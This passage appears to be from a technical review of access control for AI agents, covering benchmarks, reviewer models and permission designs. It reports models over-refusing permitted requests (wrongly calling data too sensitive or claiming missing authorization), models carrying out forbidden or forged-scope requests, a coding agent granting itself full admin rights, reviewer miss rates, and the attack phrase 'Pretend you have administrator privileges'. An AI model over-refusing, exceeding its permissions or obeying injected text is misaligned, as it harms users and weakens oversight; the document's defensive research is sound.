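A buyer or developer can test for all of these faults with two user accounts in a trial copy of the system. The tests should call tools directly rather than through a chat, because a model might decline to make a call that the server would have accepted. Each test should also include a request that ought to succeed, since a broken connection that refuses everybody would otherwise look like good security.

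Putting a distinctive made-up phrase in every confidential record lets the tester search all replies for it. In the tenant test, requests from both tenants should run at the same time, because a bug that reuses the previous request's tenant may never appear when only one person is using the system. Omar gets his administrator role back after the demotion test.

| Test | Steps | Correct result | What a failure means |
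|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in mid-session | Omar's assistant deletes a dummy deal. The firm then makes him an analyst. Without reconnecting, the assistant tries to delete another dummy deal every minute. | The first deletion works. Later ones fail within the delay the firm has chosen to accept. | The service relies on an old role. The last successful deletion shows how long the role survives. |
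| Two users behind one cache | Omar lists the tools and opens a Payroll document through the gateway. Dana sends identical requests before the stored replies expire. The tester then clears the cache and repeats the test with Dana first. | Dana gets her own list and no document. Omar gets his full list and the document in both rounds. | The server marked a reply "public" by mistake, or the gateway doesn't separate its users. |
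| Identifier from another tenant | A second tenant has its own deal 121. Dana requests deal 121 while that tenant's users are active. She then puts the second tenant's identifier in every argument that might accept it. | Dana gets her own firm's deal, and the service rejects the other tenant's identifier. | Some step finds the record without the tenant, or trusts a tenant named in the request. |
| Borrowed handle | Omar starts a payroll export. Dana's assistant requests it with his handle, and then Omar's does. | Dana gets nothing, and Omar gets the file. | The server treats possession of the handle as permission. |
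| Newly added tool | After both users have connected, the tester adds a tool for deleting deals to the server and rewrites the description of an existing tool. Once a reviewer approves the new tool, both users call it. | The gateway holds back both changes until the review. Afterwards Omar's call works and Dana's fails. | If the tools appear without a review, nobody is monitoring changes. If Dana's call works, the new tool lacks a permission check. |

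## Can the language model enforce the limit itself?

Some builders put the user's role or scopes in the model's instructions and rely on the model to refuse any request they don't allow. For Dana's assistant, the instructions might be: "You are helping Dana, an analyst. She may read and edit Sales and read Support. Refuse any other action." This is quick to set up and needs no change to the service, but in tests, models with such instructions still carry out many forbidden requests and fail to carry out many permitted ones.

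### An instruction and a check in code

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to delete a deal, and the integration layer calls Sales with a service credential that can delete anything. If the instruction is the only limit, nothing stops the deletion once the model writes the deletion call. The model's output depends on all the text in its context, including the instruction, Dana's message and any tickets it has read, so a persuasive message or unusual wording can lead it to write that call.

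With a check in code, the model may write the same call, but a program looks for (delete, Sales) among Dana's rights and refuses the call because the pair isn't there. The program doesn't read the conversation, so no wording can change the result. The check is also easier to test, because the example firm has only 12 action-app pairs, while Dana could phrase a request in any number of ways.

A check in code loses this advantage if the model supplies the user's identity. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants that serve several people at once, using tools that accept whichever requester the assistant names. Across the four assistants tested, 22% to 72% of sessions included a tool call that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or was allowed to do. The check should take Dana's identity from her token rather than from the model.

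OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to put authorization checks in the systems the model calls rather than rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives Android developers similar advice.

### SudoBench

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models enforce permissions at a fictional firm, Aquila Consulting. The firm has a Head of Strategy, a Senior Engagement Manager and four contractors, two for each of two clients. Only the Head of Strategy may open personnel files. The Head of Strategy and the Senior Engagement Manager may both open financial records, and contractors may open only their own client's files.

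The test has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, but one fact supplied by the software changes, so the model should act in one half and refuse in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always refuses scores zero. There are 45 pairs of each of these types:

- An employee asks for something, and either has the necessary scope or doesn't.
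- An employee asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in a memo, whose author is either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider.
- The memo comes from a verified colleague, and the listed scopes either cover the task or don't.

The software adds a line to the model's instructions that gives the sender's identity and verification status, and can also list the granted scopes. Another instruction tells the model to refuse anything that needs a scope missing from the list. The software can also put a label above each document with its author and whether that author is verified. In the memo scenarios, the "sender" is the memo's author and the line doesn't name the user, so the first type of pair is closest to Dana's case.

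In April and May 2026, the researchers tested four models from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and six from Chinese ones (MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1). The averages were:

| What the model received | Forbidden requests carried out | Permitted requests not carried out | Pairs with both halves right |
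|---|---|---|---|
| No identity, labels or scopes | 59.9% | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Sender and document labels | 45.6% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| Sender and scope list | 16.7% | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Sender, labels and scope list | 14.4% | 37.1% | 49.3% |
| The same, with code that blocks every forbidden call | 0% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

The scope list helped most. It cut wrongful compliance, the share of forbidden requests that models carried out, by 43 percentage points. When employees made the request themselves, wrongful compliance fell from 67.8% to 19.1%, while the share of permitted requests that failed stayed at 30.9%.

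Models also differed greatly. When given all the information, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo v2.5 Pro refused 98–100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33–61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. A firm that relies on the prompt to control access could therefore weaken that control by switching models.

The 37% failure rate on permitted requests is an upper bound on deliberate refusals, because some requests failed for other reasons. In a sample of 500 failures, models called the material too sensitive in 22% ("this is HR data", for instance) and wrongly claimed that authorization was missing in 12%. The rest included cases where the model was confused about the task and cases with no clear reason. Some runs also ended at the test's limit of five turns.

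The last row of the table was calculated from the earlier runs. A check in code can block every forbidden call if it has the right information, but it can't make a model carry out a permitted one. For memos from outsiders, the check would also have to identify which text led to the call, which is much harder than looking up a scope.

Once code blocks forbidden calls, including the scope list in the prompt makes little difference on average, but it can still help a cautious model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of permitted requests without the list and 60.0% with it. The list is therefore worth including even when code enforces the limit.

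Siu and colleagues also put false author labels or false grants of scope inside documents. Models acted on these forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted nine of 15 false scope grants, while six models accepted no forgeries. The forgeries were simple, and a determined attacker might do better.

A smaller test set in a fictional hospital showed a similar pattern. The researchers also examined the code of OpenClaw and three related agents and found that none gave the model a reliable user identifier or a list of the user's scopes. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a single trusted operator, so this omission matters mainly when several people share an agent.

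### Do newer models do better?

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, November 2026) tested newer models, including versions of GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4, on a harder task. The models had no scope list and had to check company records to see whether a request was allowed. In one example, an employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The assistant should confirm that the firm has verified the recipient before it opens the confidential bank details.

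The best of 11 model configurations handled both the legitimate and the forbidden case correctly in 59.8% of pairs. The two Gemini 4 configurations opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases, though they then avoided harmful actions. The two GPT 6.2 configurations rarely did this but refused 31.8–45.2% of legitimate requests. These rates probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary work, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to help select difficult tasks.

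The models mostly had trouble anticipating which checks they needed. In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, telling four models which checks to make raised their success from 31–86% to 97–100%. Newer models may therefore follow a clear rule well. But if a model opens a record too early, refusing later can't undo the disclosure. An object-level check in the service would have stopped the model from seeing the record.

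### ARBITER: filtering by role with language models

*ARBITER* uses language models to apply role rules during document search, in place of the permission filters described earlier. It handles a question as follows:

1. A model reads a description of each role and decides which roles could reasonably ask the question. It blocks the question if the user's role isn't among them.
2. The search program adds the user's role to the question. This makes suitable documents more likely to match but doesn't exclude the others.
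3. The model writes an answer, and a separate fact-checking model compares it with the documents found.
4. The main model reads the answer and blocks it if it contains something the user's role shouldn't see.

An administrator can define a new role by writing a paragraph in ordinary language, without relabelling any documents.

The test data came from the game Dungeons & Dragons. The documents were 603 descriptions of spells, and the roles were character classes, so a wizard could read about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. For comparison, a fixed rule matched the user's class against the classes listed for each spell. The results with Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate of four small models in ARBITER's filters, were as follows (the counts are estimates from the published precision and recall):

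| | Correct decisions | Forbidden questions let through | Permitted questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filters | 85% | About 23 of 261 | About 35 of 128 |
| Fixed rule | 91% | About 5 of 261 | About 32 of 128 |

The language-model filters let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the fixed rule did, and blocked at least as many permitted ones. With the other three models, the filters decided correctly 75–82% of the time, compared with 90–92% for the fixed rule.

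The fixed rule's errors were partly due to the test. The search sometimes missed a relevant document, and the model could answer some forbidden questions from what it already knew about a popular game. It wouldn't already know about a firm's private deals. But every spell came with accurate labels, which many firms' documents lack, so the test didn't cover the case where ARBITER would be most useful. Larger models might also make fewer mistakes.

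### Permit: changing what happens inside the model

Permit adjusts a model's internal calculations to suit the user's permissions. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called *hidden states*, which represent what the model has read so far. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that giving a model different permission rules shifts its hidden states mostly in a small number of directions. They trained a small addition to the model that makes a suitable shift directly. In the main version, at one layer, it replaces the hidden state h with:

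h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z), where z = Rh

R reduces the several thousand numbers in h to 32 that capture differences between permissions. W and b, whose values are learned separately for each permission level, change those 32 numbers. Rᵀ turns the change back into a full-length list, and α sets the strength of the change (0.5 in the main tests). The original model stays the same.

The data came from MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 documents for medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and personnel managers. Sun and colleagues added four permission levels, each with about 3,000 questions and answers, and kept a tenth of these for testing. The model received text that included restricted facts and had to answer using only the facts the user's level allowed. In one example, a user asks for a patient's personal details. The model gives only a general statement at the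 lowest level, and the patient's name, address and telephone number at the highest.

The table shows how often answers leaked a restricted fact. It also gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted facts.

| | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Leaks, Qwen2.5 7B | F1, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
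| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When the researchers added attacks such as "Pretend you have administrator privileges", Llama leaked in 14.0% of answers when the rules were in the prompt and in 1.0% with Permit.

Permit was clearly better than rules in the prompt, but even with Permit, Qwen leaked in one answer out of 40. The leak test looked only for matching text, so it could miss a paraphrase such as "in her mid-thirties". A firm needs access to the model's internals to use Permit, which rules out most models it can reach only through a supplier's interface. Other software still has to determine each user's permission level.

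Some of this data could have been protected more simply. In the sample record, the patient's telephone and identity numbers are on labelled lines, so a program could delete them before the model reads the record. Permit is more useful when a restricted fact is buried in a paragraph. Sun and colleagues recommend using it alongside existing access control, not as a replacement.

Other ways of teaching a model about roles have a similar drawback. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared instructions, a separate verification step and further training for models that write database queries. Models that leaked less tended to refuse too much.

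### What a model can judge and a fixed rule can't

Fixed rules compare labels, roles and identifiers, so they can't do much when the meaning of the text matters. For example, if Omar saves a summary of a confidential acquisition in a shared folder, a permission filter can't catch it, but a model that reads the summary might recognise the deal and warn him.

A model can also compare an action with its purpose. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues that some calls pass every credential check and still shouldn't go ahead automatically. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A second model, which reviews the agent's actions, detected the mismatch.

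Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of that reviewer. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can directly influence its decisions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

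An automated reviewer can still be much better than asking people to approve every action. In a later study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the agent's requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. When a service already stores Dana's rights, though, a reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands is no substitute for looking them up.

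### Using both kinds of check

The safest combination requires both checks to approve a call. If M is the set of calls the model approves, the earlier formula becomes:

E = S ∩ U ∩ O ∩ M

The model can mistakenly refuse an action Dana is permitted to take, but its mistaken approvals can't give her anything outside U, her own rights. If a developer let either check approve a call on its own, any mistaken approval could exceed those rights.

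Suppose 10,000 calls have passed the fixed check, and 20 of them go beyond what the user wanted. A model with the error rates of Anthropic's earlier reviewer would stop about 17 of the 20 and also block about 40 ordinary calls. Most of its refusals would be mistakes, so a refusal should lead to another attempt or a question to the user rather than end the task. In Claude Code, the agent looks for a safer method after a refusal, and the user takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

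A model can also supply information that code uses to decide whether to allow a tool call. In *ActGov* (2026), the model handles tasks such as classifying whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules decide whether the call is allowed. In *FAVA* (2026), the model translates a request into a structured list of permissions, which a logic program checks against the policy. The code can still reach the wrong result if the model misreads the text, but the model can't approve a call by itself.

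*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a model to handle steps nobody planned for. Code checks each call against permissions derived from the user's request, and if the call lacks a permission, a separate model decides whether the task needs it. On AgentDojo, a test with hidden malicious instructions, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 2.0 percentage points. Because the second model can add permissions, the service still has to enforce the user's own rights separately.

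If an index hides documents because they have no labels, a model can also suggest who should be able to read each one, and a person can then confirm the suggestion. If the firm let the model decide alone and it made mistakes as often as ARBITER did, about nine in every 100 requests for restricted material would get through.

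## Is the user's own access the right limit for an agent?

A permission cap keeps Dana's assistant from exceeding her rights, but whether the assistant should have all of them is a separate question. Some suppliers and researchers want agents to start with far fewer rights than their users have. But some jobs require an agent to have more rights than any one person has.

### The case for inheriting everything

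The firm's administrators already grant Dana's rights when she joins, change them when she moves and remove them when she leaves, so an assistant that inherits them needs no second set of rules. Nhost, which provides databases, file storage and sign-in for app developers, works this way by default. According to Nhost's *Roles & Permissions*, each request from an assistant runs with the signed-in user's existing permissions, and the database applies its usual limits on rows and columns.

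The limit also keeps audits simple. To find out what Dana's assistant could have read last March, an auditor needs only a record of Dana's rights at the time. Nobody at the firm can get more access by asking an assistant than by opening the app.

Any limit narrower than Dana's own access will sometimes block a request that she could carry out herself in a minute. She may then do the job by hand, or give her password to another agent without that limit. A strict official tool could therefore leave the firm with less control than a permissive one.

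The audit argument has a gap, because knowing what an assistant could do doesn't establish what it did. If the assistant uses a token that names only Dana, the log can't show which of them deleted a deal. Brown reports in *The Insider Problem* (2026) that Nadim Abdo, who runs identity and network access at Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that every agent should have its own identity for this reason. That is an objection to sharing Dana's identity, not her rights. The delegation form of token exchange, described earlier, names both Dana and the agent and still lets Sales apply her rights.

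### Why an agent might need less

Under full inheritance, Omar's assistant would hold all 12 action-app pairs even for a job that needs only one, such as summarising last quarter's deals. A mistaken or manipulated assistant could use any of the other 11.

An agent can also do more damage than a person with the same right, because it works faster. If Omar deleted the 200 deals in Sales by hand, at one every 30 seconds, it would take him 100 minutes, which gives him or a colleague time to notice the mistake. An assistant that made ten calls a second would finish in 20 seconds. Whoever gave Omar the right to delete deals probably expected him to do it by hand. An hourly limit on deletions would address the speed without changing his right to delete.

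Hostile text is the more serious problem. An attacker who hides an instruction in a support ticket can use whatever rights the assistant has. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant had a developer's access to every table. If assistants inherit all of their users' rights, those of the most senior employees are therefore the most valuable to attack.

Abdo concludes that an agent shouldn't, by default, get all of its user's access. It should start with none and receive only what an approved task needs, for as long as the task lasts. His example is an expense agent that reads claims, checks them against the policy and approves routine ones. It doesn't need the other permissions of the employee responsible for it.

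Microsoft sells products for managing agents' identities and permissions, so it benefits if companies agree. Brown, a technology consultant, accepts the argument but adds that someone could still talk the expense agent into approving a fake claim. The agent could not access payroll, however. A narrow limit reduces what a deceived agent can do but doesn't make the agent harder to deceive.

### Banks that refuse the customer's full access

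An outside agent that logs in to a bank with a customer's password can see and do everything the customer can. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, rejected this arrangement on an October 13, 2026 earnings call, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the bank blocks third-party agents from accessing accounts with customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open-banking providers. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that outside agents can't move money or pay bills from customers' accounts.

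This rule applies even if the customer consents. In the earlier formula, the customer has the right to make a transfer (U) and has granted it to the agent (S), but transfers are not among the actions the bank's policy allows agents to take (O).

In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) writes that banks are uneasy because many of them can't tell whether an agent is following the customer's instructions. One executive said it was hard to distinguish agents that a customer had authorized from agents that had broken in. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Mills relies on unnamed sources and gives no figure for losses. Morgan Stanley denied having seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

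There is also no US federal law that fully defines what an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the user each owe when the agent loses money, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal 中财网. Dimon said that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for doing so. JPMorgan may also have a commercial motive. Brown cites a CNBC report that the bank is testing its own agent, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money.

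Most banks already allow read-only access for outside agents or are moving towards it, Mills reports. The limits at three financial companies look like this:

| Company | What an outside agent can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Data the customer shares through an open-banking provider | Nothing in the account |
| Charles Schwab, a US broker (planned) | Balances and investment research, through an MCP server | No transfers or other high-risk actions |
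| Scalable Capital, a German bank | The customer's portfolio | Set up savings plans and place trades the customer approves, but make no payments or withdrawals |

JPMorgan extended its refusal to credit cards in November. It blocks agents from shopping with a card number the customer has given them, although agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The payments company Stripe completes agents' purchases with a single-use virtual card, a much narrower credential than the customer's own card number. Merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

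Dana's firm chose its assistant, so it has more reason to trust it than a bank has to trust a customer's agent, and a flat refusal would make little sense at the firm. The firm could more easily copy the split between reading and acting, but reading still carries risk because an agent can pass on whatever it reads.

### A separate role for assistants

Nhost lets developers give assistants less access than their users have. The developer creates a role for AI access, such as `user_mcp`, and grants it only the permissions an assistant needs. For example, the role might have read access to some tables and columns, with a filter that limits each user to certain rows. The developer then starts the MCP server with the setting `--enforce-role=user_mcp`.

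The server rejects any token with a different default role and returns a "forbidden" error. It also advertises a scope for the role so that assistants request the right kind of token. An app can keep full read and write access for people while limiting their assistants to reading. Stored files need a separate permission because access to a table doesn't include them.

If Dana's firm did this with a role that may read Sales and Support, her assistant would drop from three pairs to two, and Omar's from 12 to two. The tool for changing data would still appear in the assistant's list, but the database would reject every change the assistant attempted. A hidden instruction to delete a deal would fail for Omar, as it does for Dana.

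The assistant's role replaces the user's ordinary role in the token, and Nhost doesn't describe a step that limits the assistant to permissions both roles share. The developer therefore has to keep the assistant's role within the rights of each person who uses it. If the developer gave `user_mcp` access to a payroll table by mistake, Dana's assistant could read it even though she can't.

A fixed role also grants the same rights for every task. An assistant that sometimes edits deals needs a role that allows it to, and it keeps that right while summarising tickets. Nhost lets developers run several servers with different roles, which helps if a firm's tasks fall into a few clear groups.

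### Limits tied to one task

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose basing the limit on the user's request. They argue that a scope covers a type of action and ignores its details. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. The resulting token would also let the agent send $5,000 to somebody else.

More detailed scopes don't solve this, because each combination of amount and recipient would need its own scope, and the user may not know the amount in advance. For example, the amount in "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account" depends on the balance Citi returns. An OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets a request include exact values, but then the user has to approve each call. People who get many such approval requests tend to turn on automatic approval.

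The proposed system, PAuth, has each service work out for itself which calls the request implies. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it. The agent's software sends the text to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. It sees only the request and the list of available tools, and no outside documents that could contain hidden instructions.
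3. Ordinary code keeps the parts of that program that determine the transfer. The result is the *slice*, a description of the one call Chase should expect.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an *envelope*, which records the value and how Citi produced it, with Citi's signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300 and accepts.

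In simplified form, the slice in this example is:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my Chase account, my Citi account, balance / 4)
```

If a hidden instruction made the agent request $301 or name another recipient, the call wouldn't match the slice, and Chase would ask the user about that exact transfer. The same method would protect Dana from the instruction in the support ticket. Her request to summarise a ticket doesn't imply changing any deal, so Sales would ask her before changing one.

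Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. Many of the original task descriptions came from an older security test and left details out, so the researchers wrote a complete version of each.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without an extra question to the user | Departures stopped |
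|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Complete | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" means the service asked the user, who could still approve the call. The perfect score on departures mostly follows from the design, because an exact comparison rejects any altered amount if the slice is correct. The model's translation is the uncertain part. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them accurate, but by then the tasks spelled out every detail.

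The original wording is closer to how people write. One request was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone else's message. The complete version gives her name, her email address and two channels. Sharma and colleagues recommend that an agent look up such details and ask the user to confirm the fuller text. The security of this method depends on the user reading that text carefully.

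Each service has to run its own translation, which cost only $0.002 to $0.038 per task, but every service also receives the user's whole request. If Dana's request covered both a deal and a colleague's sick leave, Sales would see the part about the sick leave.

A slice records what Dana asked for, which may be more than she is allowed to do. If she asks the assistant to delete a deal, the deletion is in the slice, and Sales still has to refuse it. With T as the set of calls the task implies, the effective permission becomes:

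E = T ∩ U ∩ O

This suits payments and bookings, where the user can state the result in advance. It suits open-ended work less well. An instruction like "Answer the angry customers in the Support inbox" doesn't determine who will receive a reply or what the reply will contain, so the services would have to ask about nearly every message.

The amount of access an agent needs also depends on how it decides to do a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 review by Zhou and Zhang, compares two ways to prepare a report. An agent could process the approved records locally, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even though the agent could prepare the report without the extra access.

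They therefore want the agent to look for a suitable plan within its existing permissions before it asks for more. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set the agent already has, it should choose a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies:

A(π) ⊆ G

An agent may have to explore before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for this exploration, then treating any further access as a separate request.

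### When an agent needs rights of its own

Some work has no user whose rights would fit. An agent that sorts the Support inbox overnight runs when nobody is signed in. The firm could let it use Dana's stored access, but when she left, the agent would either stop working or keep using the rights of someone who no longer works there. If the agent had its own identity, the firm could let it read tickets and assign them to a queue, without giving it access to Sales. It could then open tickets that Dana can't, but would otherwise have less access than she does.

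A shared team agent raises the same problem during the day. If it answers in a channel with Dana, Omar and three colleagues, and is limited only by Omar's access, it could reveal payroll data to the others. The earlier rule for shared conversations, which allows only documents that every participant may read, would prevent this but could leave the agent with little to work from. The team could instead give the agent a fixed set of folders and tell everyone in the channel what it can read.

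In other cases, people need answers based on data they may not read. Dana might reasonably ask how her region's sales compare with the company average, or whether an offer to a new analyst fits the salary range. An agent with its own access to Sales and Payroll could answer without showing her any individual deal or payslip. A permission cap would force it to refuse, because the answer depends on records outside U.

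Such an agent can reveal the records through a series of answers. Suppose the firm lets it report average salaries for any group of at least five people. Dana asks about a team of six, including Omar, and the average is €65,000. She then asks about the other five, whose average is €60,000. Omar must earn 6 × 65,000 − 5 × 60,000 = €90,000. Both answers complied with the rule, and Dana may have had an innocent reason for each question.

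The agent's memory can leak data the same way as the saved summary described earlier. If a shared agent stores a note of what Omar tells it about the confidential acquisition, the note can turn up in an answer to Dana weeks later.

The proposed safeguards control what leaves the agent as well as what it reads. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to open a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. *Information-flow control* labels restricted data and applies the same label to anything the agent derives from it. A figure calculated from Payroll would keep the Payroll label, and the agent couldn't show it to Dana unless a rule allowed its release (*declassification*).

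Several research systems use this approach. Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout an agent's work. CaMeL separates planning a task from processing data, and checks where each value came from before a tool uses it. GAAP keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks, which is the kind of record a service would need to detect the two salary questions. All three depend on accurate labels and sensible release rules, and a rule about groups of five can look sensible but still let someone work out a salary by subtracting one answer from the other.

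Someone with the right authority also has to approve each release. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a system asks a source whether a draft may go outside the company and accepts only a yes or no. An attacker can fit very little into that answer, but a wrong "yes" still sends the draft out, so the system has to check that the source is entitled to decide.

Agents with their own identities need shared limits too. If a firm wants one new laptop and sends two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. A central record can prevent this if each agent has to reserve the purchase before making it. When a purchase times out, the record has to keep the reservation until someone finds out whether the order went through.

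Brown suggests asking of any agent with standing access whether its permission expires, whether its boundary is kept where the model can't edit it, and whether a named person can shut the agent off. The last question matters most for an overnight agent, because no user is watching it work.

### Resources an agent creates or acquires

A permission calculation normally covers apps and records that already exist. Agents can also create a cloud server, open an account, obtain a key or start another agent, and each of these may have its own permissions. To run a weekly report, Omar's assistant might create an access key for Sales. If the key allows all four actions and never expires, it would still work after the firm demotes him.

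Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give an example in which every ordinary check succeeds. A task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated server that can only read data. The agent orders one, the price is correct, the payment is valid and the provider confirms delivery. But the server comes with an administrator's credential and can act on outside networks. A rule that checked only the order and the payment would not catch this.

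Budgets don't cover some other cases. An agent limited to one helper could register four free ones under different names. It could also buy a key and get a refund while the key kept working.

Cloud providers have partial protections. Amazon's cloud service separates permission to start a server from permission to give that server a particular role. Google's requires the right to act as an account before someone can attach that account to a resource. Zhu and Wang want a general rule that works across providers and also covers free accounts and new agents. In their design, a *broker* (a program between the agent and the provider) handles each acquisition in six stages:

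1. **Propose.** The broker checks that the agent may try to obtain this kind of resource.
2. **Reserve.** It sets aside the money or quota needed.
3. **Dispatch.** It sends the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** It stores whatever comes back where the agent can't use it.
5. **Resolve.** A program reads the provider's own records to establish what the resource can actually do.
6. **Activate.** The broker compares those abilities, and everything else the task has acquired, with the limits set at the start.

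The $20 server would fail at the last stage. If a resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it but never the credential, and the broker checks each later use. The limits can also cover combinations, so an agent might be allowed to hold a key that reads sensitive data or one that publishes to the web, but not both.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including that an acquisition can't widen the task's authority and that a refund can't restore a used-up allowance. The proofs assume that every acquisition and later use goes through the broker, and that the provider's records are authentic. When a provider gives the agent a raw key, the design can't accept the resource unless a gateway keeps the key from the agent.

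In the researchers' tests, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller trial with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, it completed both legitimate cases, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorization. The researchers designed these cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the software follows its own rules. In their audit of existing sources, none of the 32 units they examined supplied everything the broker needs to decide on activation, so a firm would have to combine information from several places.

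### What the reviews say about testing

In their September review, Surapani and colleagues say a firm should be able to trace each of an agent's important actions to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three from start to finish. The largest gaps they identify are in checks at the moment of each tool call and in limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. For instance, Dana's assistant is allowed to open each of her 160 deals, and a check on each call wouldn't stop it from copying all 160 into one file.

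Zhou and Zhang sort the research into four groups and list what each method relies on:

| Approach | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving limits from rules or the task | Choosing the permissions a plan needs | A translation that keeps the intended restriction |
| Identity and delegation | A token that each agent can only narrow | Services that interpret the grant correctly, and up-to-date records of revoked access |
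| Checks on actions | Testing a tool call and its arguments | Every operation passing through the check, and accurate descriptions of what each tool does |
| Information-flow control | Labels that follow data into summaries | Accurate labels and sound rules for release |

A system can fail where two of these parts meet, even if each part works. In one example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential whose only scope is "send mail". The mail service accepts it for a message to Bob because it never received the limits on recipient and content.

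Zhou and Zhang also want tests to cover what an agent could have done as well as what it did. An assistant might complete 100 tasks without deleting anything while holding a token that could delete every deal in Sales. SudoBench measures which requests models carry out, so it can't detect this excess access. Sharma and colleagues tested for it directly by sending forbidden calls to the services, whether or not a model would have made them. But they used mock services and invented data, and had no real users who might approve a bad transfer without reading it.
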